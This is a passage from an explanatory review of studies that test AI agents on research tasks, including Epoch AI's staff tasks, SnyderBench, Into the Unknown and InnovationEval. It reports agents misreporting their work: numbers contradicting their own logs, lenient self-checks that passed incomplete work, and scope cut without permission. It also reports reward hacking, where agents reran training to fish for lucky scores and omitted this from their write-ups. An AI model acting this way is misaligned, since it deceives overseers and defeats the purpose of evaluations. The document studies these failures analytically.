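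A score also helps an agent decide when to stop, because the agent can tell when it has reached a target or when further changes no longer help. In the 24-hour runs by Brilliantov and colleagues, results improved quickly at first and levelled off after about five to ten hours. Without a score, the agents in Deep Data Research often stopped too early. But Au and colleagues found that even agents with a score often ended their search after a few working solutions, with much of their time unused.

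Perhaps the greatest benefit of a fixed score is that the agent's misunderstandings waste less time. About 680 of the 700 changes Karpathy's agent tried did not help, so its ideas about what would work were usually wrong. Each wrong idea took up only about five minutes, because the agent did not have to judge the result itself. In the fly study, an agent that misread an image could build hours of work on the mistake. This is also why autoresearch agents can often skip exploratory analysis without much harm. Somebody has already decided which data to use and what counts as an improvement, and the agent can learn much of the rest by trial and error.

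The protection does not cover data that the score leaves out. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, used Karpathy's loop to look for better ways of combining 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Three searches ran 661 experiments in total. On the data used for scoring, the winning methods from the three searches had errors 14%, 49% and 19% smaller than those of a simple average of the forecasts. Shin then tested the methods on data from 2017 to 2025 that the agents had not been given. The first two still beat the average, by 5% and 19%, but the third was 9% worse. These differences are uncertain because the new data covers only 36 quarters.

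An agent can inflate its score by rerunning the same code and keeping the luckiest result. Pursuing a score can also lead it to depart from its instructions. Shin asked for a better way to tune one method and told the agent not to combine it with others, though the instructions also encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled. In the second search, the agent gradually gave up on tuning and built a different method that ranks the forecasters and corrects their biases. This was not what Shin had asked for, but it had the best score of the three on both the old and the new data.

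## Epoch AI's staff tasks: clear assignments and matters of judgment

An autoresearch agent gets a score from a program after every attempt, but a colleague or manager judges most people's work and may never have written down everything that makes it good enough. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, held agents to this kind of human standard in autumn 2026, when it gave them its own employees' work. The best agents met about two-thirds of Epoch's requirements for its staff in October, and one met about four-fifths in November, but none fully met the standard on any task.

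### Eleven pieces of staff work

In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho made a first attempt at testing AI on tasks from Ho's job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes these tasks, which included rebuilding the web interface of an economic model with more than forty settings. A task counted as completed only if Ho would want to use the result in practice. The AI failed every task, but Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

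Epoch then expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why they did not rely on ordinary benchmarks. Many compare new models with older ones rather than with people, most include only work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. A high score may therefore be weak evidence that a model can do a job.

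In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context that a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch graded the results by hand, using a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

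### Why 65% is still a fail

The agents averaged 65% by doing much of each of the 11 jobs, but they finished none of them. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. An agent could also average 65% by doing seven jobs perfectly and producing almost nothing for the other four, and an employer could use that agent straight away for the seven.

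The share of requirements met is also a poor guide to how much work remains. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. Suppose an employee would need ten hours to write a report and two to check an agent's draft of it. If the unmet requirements account for 35% of the original work, fixing them takes another 3.5 hours and the draft saves 4.5 hours. If they account for 80%, fixing them takes eight hours and the draft saves no time.

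This helps explain why rising scores can have little practical effect for a long time. If a task has ten independent requirements, the chances of meeting each one multiply, as they did for the stages of the fly pipeline. An agent that meets each requirement 65% of the time will meet all ten in about 1% of its submissions, compared with 11% at 80% and 60% at 95%. Hong and colleagues expect a similar pattern, in which people hand over each task once models can meet its whole standard.

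"Rejected or revised" covers a wide range of outcomes, though. Most employees' first drafts also need revision, and employees normally get comments and a second try. Ho's February test allowed two rounds of comments on one task, but the October test allowed none. The October scores therefore show whether an agent can do the job unsupervised. An agent that fails by this standard could still be quite useful to someone willing to comment on its drafts.

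### The same subject on both sides

Hong and colleagues, who count coding and data analysis as clearly defined tasks, found that models did better at such tasks than at ones that required picking up a pattern from examples or using judgment. Mantell and Stewart give designing informative experiments and interpreting results as examples of tasks that models do less well. The contrast applies to the leading closed models. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined work, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have been enough for them.

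Data analysis is among the strengths, although agents did poorly at it in several of the earlier studies. Data analysis can be closely specified or left open, as the requests about the company's orders were, so an employer can't tell which tasks to hand over by sorting them by subject.

Charts are the clearest example, because Epoch's results include both a well-specified charting task and one that required judgment. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try. When Epoch asked it to design a graphic and supplied many examples of the house style, it crammed in so much information that the result was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same assignment made a clean, simple chart.

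Fable had to infer the test of success from the examples. This is hard because a finished chart doesn't show what the designer left out. An agent can copy the colours and fonts from examples like these and still miss the decision that made them readable. A written rule, such as a limit of one message per chart, might have helped, though Epoch doesn't report trying one.

Open-endedness alone doesn't make a task hard for these models. Hong and colleagues say that AI systems can generate promising research directions, a very open-ended task, but have trouble turning them into workable experiments. Designing an experiment is harder because it has to be affordable, measure the right thing and rule out other explanations, and one bad choice can ruin it, while a list of directions can be good in many ways and isn't much harmed by a few weak entries.

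The evidence for the overall pattern is fairly thin. Epoch set eleven tasks in five areas, about two per area, and each model tried each task once. The open-ended tasks may also have been longer or had stricter rubrics. Epoch did not test clear and open-ended versions of the same task, so its results show where models did badly but don't isolate the cause.

### The experiment with too few tokens

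One of the October tasks shows how an agent can run an experiment and draw the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models in a pilot, a small trial of a planned study. This included setting a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce in a run. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this usually counts towards the limit. If a model uses up the budget while reasoning, the run ends without an answer.

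GPT-6 Astra set the budget too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, when they resulted from a flaw in its own setup.

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Two models each attempt 100 questions, and 22% of all runs end without an answer. Model A reasons at greater length, so more of its runs end this way than Model B's.

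| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong | 10 | 21 |
| No answer | 30 | 14 |
| Right with a larger budget | 84 | 72 |

If the missing answers count as wrong, B wins by five points. With enough tokens, A gets 24 of its 30 missing answers right and B gets seven of its 14, so A wins by 12 points. Leaving out the unanswered questions can also distort the comparison, because models tend to reason longest on the hardest questions, so each model would be scored on a different and easier test.

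The flaw is easy to confirm once someone suspects it. The software that runs a model normally records whether the model stopped by itself or hit the limit, and the researcher can rerun a few of the empty cases with a larger budget to see whether answers appear. Researchers run pilots partly to catch problems like this before they spend money on the full study. This pilot exposed the problem, but GPT-6 Astra reported it as a finding.

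GPT-6 Astra noticed the missing answers but explained them wrongly, much as GPT-5.4 did in the fly study when it saw that its images were tilted and blamed the wings. The mistake didn't depend on a wrong calculation, since 22% of the runs did fail. Those failures would have been a legitimate finding in a study of what models can do within a fixed number of tokens. But here GPT-6 Astra had set the token limit itself and then reported it as a limit of the models.

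An employer would find an error like this hard to catch, because they would have to ask why so many answers were missing and have enough experience with such experiments to suspect the budget.

### The November results

Epoch published a second round on 17 November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

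The gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index values for October are from Mantell and Stewart, and the value for Fable 5.2 is from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Round | Capabilities index | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
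| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Both companies' models appear to have improved on benchmarks between the two rounds, but only Anthropic's appear to have improved at Epoch's work. However, the two rounds may have used different tasks or grading. The summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* refers to "real Epoch work tasks" and an "employee standard", much as October's reports do, but doesn't say whether the tasks or rubrics had changed. If the November tasks were harder, GPT-6.2 Astra may have improved as well. Comparing the models within November is safer, and it suggests that a benchmark index can fail to show large differences in how well models do a job.

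Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In its published work on this subject, Epoch has estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. A question about capacity like this has a definite answer, though the analyst has to find and weigh the evidence. Contractor level is below what Epoch expects of its staff, but organisations pay for contractors' work and have employees check it, so this result may matter more in practice than the overall score.

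In the research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Reusing ideas is a particular handicap in work such as InnovationEval, the test of machine-learning discovery described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Autoresearch suppresses the reliance on first attempts because its loop makes the agent try again, however the agent judges its latest result. In Epoch's tasks, the agent had to decide for itself that a draft needed more work.

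The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This could help explain why they kept their first attempts, since an agent that overrates its draft is less likely to revise it. The preference also supports Epoch's decision to grade by hand, because a model judge that shared it would have overrated the agents' work, probably most on tasks where quality is a matter of judgment.

### One employer's standard

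The graders know what Epoch would publish, so they can judge whether Epoch could hand over the job. But they also know the house style, so they may mark down choices that another employer would accept. For example, some publications would welcome a denser chart than Epoch's designers like. The scores also come from a single institute that produces research, graphics and data tools, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of jobs.

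A few tasks can strongly affect the averages. If the November round also had 11 tasks, the 17-point gap between the two leaders adds up to 187 points across all of them. Two tasks could account for the whole gap if Fable 5.2 met nearly every requirement on them and GPT-6.2 Astra met almost none. A difference spread evenly over all 11 tasks would be much better evidence that Fable is better at this kind of work.

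Epoch's choice of tasks also makes the models look slightly worse than they are. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If Epoch had kept it as a twelfth task and Fable had scored 100% on it, Fable's average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. The effect on the headline finding is larger. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will nearly always be ones that no model can do, however many tasks Epoch has already handed over to models.

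Epoch now partly automates the chart step in its daily work, even though Fable succeeds only "most of the time". A person can usually see within seconds that a basic chart is wrong and ask for another, so an occasional failure wastes little time. Finding GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token budget, however, would have required checking how the experiment was set up.

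## SnyderBench and Into the Unknown: choosing questions and pursuing open problems

Epoch's graders could judge the agents' work because they already knew how to do it themselves. Nobody yet has the answer to an open research problem, and someone first has to decide that the problem is worth solving. Two groups tested these parts of research separately in autumn 2026. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had models choose a question and plan a study, but not carry it out. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research direction and had them run the experiments and write the paper.

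### Blind comparisons with a leading political scientist

Hall and Myers named their test, SnyderBench, after James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who was Hall's PhD advisor and is still a frequent co-author. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, pairing an important question with a design that could credibly answer it. Each model saw summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good work and made 15 attempts, which produced more than 260 usable proposals in total.

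Graders then compared pairs of proposals without knowing who had written them. One came from a model, and the other was a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper. Some of the graders were AI models. The others were PhD candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They answered two questions about each pair:

- Which design would answer its own research question more convincingly?
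- Which proposal would teach us more about something important in American politics, if nobody knew the answers yet?

On design, Hall and Myers report that GPT-4 beat Snyder in only 9% of comparisons, and that almost every model released before 2026 did worse than Snyder. Since January 2026, almost all of the two companies' frontier models have done better than Snyder. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which is weak evidence because the two groups may differ in many other ways. Newer models look for natural experiments, where something close to chance decides who is affected, such as an election won by a few votes. All the models saw the same examples of Snyder's work, so the examples alone can't explain the change.

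On the choice of question, most of the newest models still lose to Snyder, and graders found their questions substantially less valuable.

Fifteen proposals are too few to measure a single model precisely. If graders compared each proposal once and a model won nine of the 15, its win rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 80%. More comparisons of the same proposals would narrow this range only partly, because a new set from the same model might be better or worse. The improvement in 2026 is more certain than any one model's score, since it appears in nearly all the new models.

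### Why models might win on design and lose on questions

The human baseline is probably harder to beat on questions than on design. Papers become highly cited partly because their questions turn out to matter, which means Hall and Myers were comparing a model's ordinary attempts with some of Snyder's most successful ones. But standards for research design have risen since Snyder's older papers, and a model trained on recent work has learned the newer methods.

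A proposal also doesn't have to be tested on data. Snyder's designs had to work with existing records, while a model can propose an elegant natural experiment that needs records no one can find. Si, Hashimoto and Yang, whose work Lee and colleagues cite, found that the apparent novelty of ideas from language models largely disappeared when people carried them out.

This may explain why the models in Epoch AI's tasks were instead better at suggesting research directions than at designing experiments, since Epoch's experiments had to work in practice. The models also only had to suggest promising directions, not questions better than those in a famous scholar's best papers.

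Hall and Myers are unsure whether models lack a sense of what matters or there is no stable standard to meet. Their human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that a good question might be a "relational good", something people value because a human made it. That explanation fits poorly with a blind comparison, unless the graders could tell which proposals came from a model.

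The models' losses also remain meaningful despite disagreement among graders. Suppose two graders each prefer Snyder's question 70% of the time, but for unrelated reasons. They will choose the same proposal in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs, the rate expected by chance given their preferences. The models would still clearly lose on average. But the disagreement rules out a reliable verdict on a single proposal, so developers would have trouble using such verdicts as a training signal.

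### The measure that doubles every three months

Hall and Myers also mention evidence that seems to contradict theirs. They say an analysis by the research group P-Zero finds that AI already directs its own research better than human experts do, and that this ability has doubled every three months since December 2025. Those figures match the ones Sherburn (2026) reported in *TasteVal* in October.

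Sherburn defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measures only the last two. Each of the eight tasks is a fixed problem in AI research. The model chooses which experiments to run, a separate coding agent carries them out, and the model interprets the results and plans the next round. A run ends after 40 hours on an H100, a chip used for training AI, or after 120 hours in total. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used their best attempt at each task as the baseline.

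Taste is measured by how little computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert reached a certain score after 20 hours of experiments and a model reached it after ten, the model's multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3, and its cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The 95% interval for the multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably better than the experts on these tasks, but it is unclear by how much.

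The three-month doubling time (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months) also applies only to this multiplier. Measured by final score, performance doubled every 14.6 months and did not speed up in December 2025. The two measures can differ this much because extra computing usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose an expert gains five points each time the computing doubles and ends with 50 points. A model that is always ten points ahead would reach 50 points with a quarter of the computing, a multiplier of 4, but its final score of 60 would be only 20% higher.

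Much of the apparent conflict with SnyderBench arises because Hall and Myers describe Sherburn's result as a measure of self-directed research. The models in Sherburn's test never chose a problem, so their results should be compared with the SnyderBench results on design, where models also overtook the human baseline in 2026. The other differences matter less. Experiments in AI research give quick numerical feedback, which a political science proposal does not. Sherburn's experts also had a time limit to solve problems they had not chosen, whereas Snyder's papers were finished work.

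OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* uses "research taste" in another sense, to mean the judgment calls within an analysis, such as when to revise the initial plan. Its benchmark specifies in advance the quantity that the model has to estimate, so a model can score high on taste without having chosen the question.

### Fifteen open problems from the national laboratories

| Test | Research question | Experiments | How graders judge the result |
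|---|---|---|---|
| SnyderBench | The model chooses it | The model plans them, but nobody runs them | Preference between two proposals |
| TasteVal | Fixed | The model plans them and another agent runs them | A score and the computing used to reach it |
| Into the Unknown | Fixed by a scientist | The agent plans and runs them | Conditions stated in advance, many of which call for judgment |

Lee and colleagues worked with ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories. For each of 15 papers, one of its authors proposed a follow-up that nobody had published and listed the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. The subjects include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half of the follow-ups are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate. These have no single score to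 improve, and the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

The agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed description of the task. It could use the internet and had no time limit. Lee and colleagues restarted it whenever it stopped, up to five times, until it judged its work complete.

There were three groups of conditions:

- Integrity: the paper describes the work truthfully, and every reported number comes from a recorded result.
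- Completeness: the agent has handed in all the required code, logs and other files.
- Sufficiency: the work reaches the scientist's standard. In one task, for example, the strongest result was to match two older methods with at most half the measurements on at least four of five test problems.

The agents knew all of these conditions in advance. Claude Opus 5 drafted them from the scientists' proposals, and the scientists then made 112 edits. To grade each submission, GPT-6 Astra read the paper and inspected the files four times, and a condition counted as met only if the model judged it met in at least three of the four readings. A valid paper had to meet every condition, and none of the 135 did.

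| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met | Papers passing the integrity check (of 15) | Papers meeting at least 90% of the sufficiency criteria (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
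| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra did best by a clear margin. It also wrote the only paper that was both honest and complete, but that paper fell short of the scientist's standard.

The all-or-nothing rule explains some of the failures. Each paper had about 18 integrity criteria, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would meet all of them in only about 15% of its papers. But none of the papers by the six weakest agents met even 90% of their integrity criteria. Missing paperwork also contributed to many failures, since 128 papers lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments.

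The zero for sufficiency is harder to interpret. Nobody has solved these problems, and Lee and colleagues had no humans attempt them, so nobody knows whether a good scientist could meet all the conditions. A direction may not work, and a careful paper reporting that failure could still miss its scientific targets. The judge found that 83 papers had missed such targets. By contrast, any agent could in principle have met the integrity criteria, whatever its experiments showed.

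### A plasma paper that failed its own test

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one of the failed papers, about laser beams that cross inside a plasma (a gas of charged particles) and transfer energy from one to the other. A theory predicts how much energy is transferred. The scientist wanted to know where the theory stops matching detailed simulations when the magnetic field is strong, and which of its assumptions fails first.

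Claude ran its simulations at a reduced scale. Before starting, it committed to checking whether they reproduced the published results with an error of at most 0.30. They did at two of the four points it compared, but the errors at the other two were 0.36 and 0.81. Claude's plausible explanation was that part of the effect builds up along the beam's path, so a shorter path gives a different answer.

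It could have run longer simulations at those points. Instead it decided it had used the wrong check, and compared the reduced simulations with the theory's predictions for the same reduced scale. Three of the four points passed. This is partly circular, because the study was meant to find where the theory fails.

Claude then went through a final checklist and confirmed that the files were present, the original plan was unchanged, and all 73 simulations had finished. It reported that every check had passed, but none of them covered the failed comparison.

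The paper openly reports that the first check failed at two of four points, but another sentence in it is more troubling. In Claude's analysis, the theory had broken down in only one of the tests that varied the beam's intensity, where the beam was weak and the signal was below the noise. About 70 steps later, Claude wrote in the paper that the only such case involved a beam eight times as intense, and gave a different physical cause. Unless a later analysis had changed the result, that sentence was false and contradicted Claude's own records.

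Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that agents had checked their work too leniently in 58. In one of these, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then built a completion check from that schedule. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. In 34 of the runs, agents recognised they had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it, as Claude did with the plasma simulations. In 21, they reduced the scope of the work without permission.

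More time would probably not have helped the agents. GPT-6 Astra typically finished in 1.3 hours and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 19.5 hours, and an agent's results were no better on problems where it worked longer.

### False claims: exploration or honesty?

Of the 114 papers that failed the integrity check, 90 did not match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. These failures look like lies, but some may have happened because the agent lost track of what it had done.

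Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, searched the agents' files to find where the false numbers came from. They checked 211 reported results by hand and found support for 158. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or a rival method. In one case, an agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. The remaining six results had no source in the files. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are real results reported as something else.

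The other mismatches are often small. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Only two of the 135 papers presented results as computed when the agent had typed them directly into the code, which would be clear evidence of cheating.

This evidence makes fabrication unlikely as the main cause, but it doesn't clear the agents of dishonesty, because reporting a rival method's better score as one's own is also a misattribution. The direction of the errors would help to separate carelessness from bias, since a merely careless agent should make its own method look worse about as often as better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report the direction, though it could be worked out from the claims they labelled. The records of the runs can show what an agent knew, and in InnovationEval, another research test,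 agents knowingly reported only their best results.

Most of these errors don't look like failures of exploration either. Checking whether a number in the paper matches the log is a well-specified task, and the agents knew they would be judged on it. Six of the nine still failed on every paper, which is a counterexample to the general pattern of agents doing better at well-specified tasks.

However, exploration probably makes such mistakes more likely, because an agent that changes its method halfway leaves behind many similar results and some outdated text. Claude Opus 5 switched to a new sampling rule late in one project, and its paper still contained a proof and an algorithm for the old rule. It repeated the same mechanical checks for several rounds without noticing either error, and found both when it finally read the paper from beginning to end.

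The count of 114 failures also depends on which model grades the papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers with the same criteria, and it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. If the two judges differed in the same way on all 135 papers, roughly 84 would fail. GPT-6 Astra had also graded its own papers, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the lead of OpenAI's models, because Claude also found the fewest faults in their papers.

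In all 41 judgments that Lee and colleagues compared, the scientists agreed with the judge about whether a paper had achieved its goal. On scientific quality and impact, the judge agreed with only 64% of the scientists' criticisms that its criteria covered. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how that work had motivated the new method, while the judge had praised the same passages for their thorough comparisons.

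If most false numbers are misattributed, better record-keeping should prevent many of them, for example by having a program copy each number from the result file into the paper. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. In the experiment's first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Across the whole experiment, humans set the research topics, and the agents still had few new ideas.

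## InnovationEval: discovering a training method from a bare goal

*Into the Unknown* tested agents on investigations that a scientist had already chosen. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, published in October 2026, tests whether agents can both find a promising idea and carry it out. Epoch gave two models a goal, a large computing budget and a method to beat, then compared their results with those in a research paper that neither had seen (Owen and Bye). One model achieved between 15% and 35% of the human researchers' improvement, depending on how one counts, and the other achieved none.

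### A fixed score and an open path

The agents had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers take a language model that can already predict text and train it to solve problems or follow instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 worked in a sandbox without internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 100 AI chips for 30 hours, which costs thousands of dollars. To succeed, their technique had to score better than a strong existing method.

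The scoring metric was fixed, so the agents always knew what would count as an improvement, but they had to work out where one might come from. This meant thinking of ideas, implementing them, training models, interpreting the results, and deciding whether to continue, change course or give up.

Karpathy's autoresearch agent could try hundreds of ideas that failed because it tested each one in minutes. Testing a post-training method takes much longer. In the paper that Epoch chose as its target, each training run used four chips for about six hours, or 24 GPU-hours. If the agents' runs were similar in size, 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for about 125. An agent with so few attempts has to choose them well. It can use the score to rank the ideas it has already tried, but the score is little help in thinking of the next one.

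### Self-distillation, the method to match

The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as an alternative to the widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, a model answers the same question several times and an automatic check marks each answer. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets a value of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every token in an answer gets the same value, even if only one of them was a mistake. If all eight answers are wrong, all the values are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

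SDPO uses the model as its own teacher. The model first answers the question, then sees the question again together with feedback, such as an error message or a correct answer from another attempt. It doesn't write a new answer. Instead, SDPO checks how likely the model now finds each token of its original answer, compared with before:

value of a token = log (probability with feedback / probability without feedback).

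In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's answer includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model gave the "+ 1" in its code a probability of 0.9 before reading the feedback and 0.1 after. The value of that token is log(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2, so training makes it less likely. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have values near zero, so their probabilities hardly change. The model therefore learns which part of its answer was wrong without help from a stronger model.

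On competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a correct answer from another attempt, it averaged 70.2% against 66.6%.

The second gain was uneven. Hübotter and colleagues tested two models on five subjects, and after five hours of training, SDPO was ahead of GRPO in seven of the ten combinations. One combination, chemistry with the model Olmo3-7B, accounted for about 70% of the total lead. Someone who had tried the idea on only a few of the others might have thought it barely worth pursuing.

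### What the two models achieved

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of the method was outside the scope of the task. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part within scope, the figure fell to 15%.

Training time matters because longer training raises scores by itself. In the experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, GRPO brought Qwen3-8B to 65.9% on chemistry within one hour and 74.5% within five. That 8.6-point gain is larger than SDPO's 6.4-point lead over GRPO after five hours. If a slow method gets the same number of training steps as a fast one, it also gets extra hours, which a user could have spent training longer with the old method. SDPO adds little time, since a model can compute the probabilities in an existing answer much faster than it can generate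 a new one.

Fifteen percent of SDPO's published gains would also be small in absolute terms, at 1.1 points on the programming problems or 0.5 points on science and tool use. Differences this small can easily arise by chance.

Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. Human researchers also build on existing methods, and several groups soon did so with SDPO. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) describes a method that uses GRPO to learn from a model's correct answers and SDPO to learn from its wrong ones. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) weights SDPO's training signal by how often the model gets a question right. Both papers name the method they started from. An AI company that just wanted a better model would be happy with a combination of old methods that worked well, but the task in InnovationEval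 is to discover a new method, and Sol's gain was small anyway.

Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all, although its write-up claimed that it did.

### How rerunning the same code inflates a score

Both models ran into difficulties and started repeating nearly identical training runs. Training is partly random, for example in which answers the model produces, so two runs of the same code end with different scores. An agent that keeps the best of several runs will usually get an above-average score, even if its method has no effect.

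Suppose an agent runs a useless method ten times, and the scores follow a normal distribution around the baseline. A single run has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that all ten runs stay below that level is

0.933^10 ≈ 0.50.

The best of ten runs scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean about half the time. Its expected score is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, because the best run occasionally scores much higher by chance.

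To see how this could affect an InnovationEval result, assume the standard deviation between runs is one percentage point and the true gain is zero. The last column compares the false gain with SDPO's 3.6-point gain on science and tool use.

| Number of runs | Expected gain of the best run | Share of SDPO's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0% |
| 2 | 0.56 points | 16% |
| 5 | 1.16 points | 32% |
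| 10 | 1.54 points | 43% |
| 20 | 1.87 points | 52% |

With ten runs, an agent that had discovered nothing would appear to achieve more of SDPO's gain than Sol did on the generous reading. This false gain is proportional to the standard deviation between runs, so it would be twice as large if the standard deviation were two points. It grows only slowly with the number of runs, and most of it comes from the first few, so an agent can get a useful-looking result without using much of its budget on reruns.

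Both models' records show they knew the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Training on automatically scored tasks may encourage it. They leave open whether the models were cheating on purpose, confused or incoherent. Fable's description of its own reruns makes it hard to believe that Fable was confused. Sol had a record of similar behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected cheating by Sol on software tasks more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

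### What honest reporting would have required

Rerunning a method is good practice if the researcher reports all the runs. The reruns that made a useless method look good could have shown that it was useless if the agents had decided in advance how many runs to do, run the baseline equally often, and reported the average and spread for both. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be √(2/10) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations, so a method that did nothing would usually show a difference within about 0.9 standard deviations of zero.

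Choosing the best checkpoint can be legitimate too. Hübotter and colleagues report the highest score that each method reached within a time limit, but they do this for both SDPO and GRPO, so luck helps both methods, whereas Fable 5 gave extra chances only to its own technique. An agent that wants to submit its highest-scoring checkpoint can test it again on questions it didn't use to choose it, just as an analyst can explore one half of a dataset and confirm the findings on the other.

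The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* has a good example of such checking. Fable proposed several ways to train an image classifier faster. An audit after the run separated the real improvements from the ones that exploited the rules, and the solution ran 200 times, which reduced the standard error of the average to 7% of the standard deviation between runs. The baseline also needs checking. When the AI company Prime Intellect had agents optimize a small training task, its stricter check put the baseline at 3,290 training steps, not the 3,250 on the public leaderboard. The agents started from the higher number, which was fair because their results had to pass the same check.

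Averages and error bars still don't show which part of a method produced a gain. Researchers find this out by removing one part at a time and training again. Both models described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little. The models also barely acknowledged existing work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had relied on it. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups misled by leaving things out, not by saying anything directly untrue. Omissions are harder to check for than false numbers. A reader who looked up every figure in Sol's write-up would not have learned about the reruns, so researchers had to go through the agents' work themselves, which takes up some of the time that an AI researcher is supposed to save.

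The agents were free to stop and report that they had found nothing. R&D World, a trade publication, describes a study of AI-written research in which agents had to produce a paper whatever they found, so they had more reason to present a weak result as a success.

### When the models already knew the method

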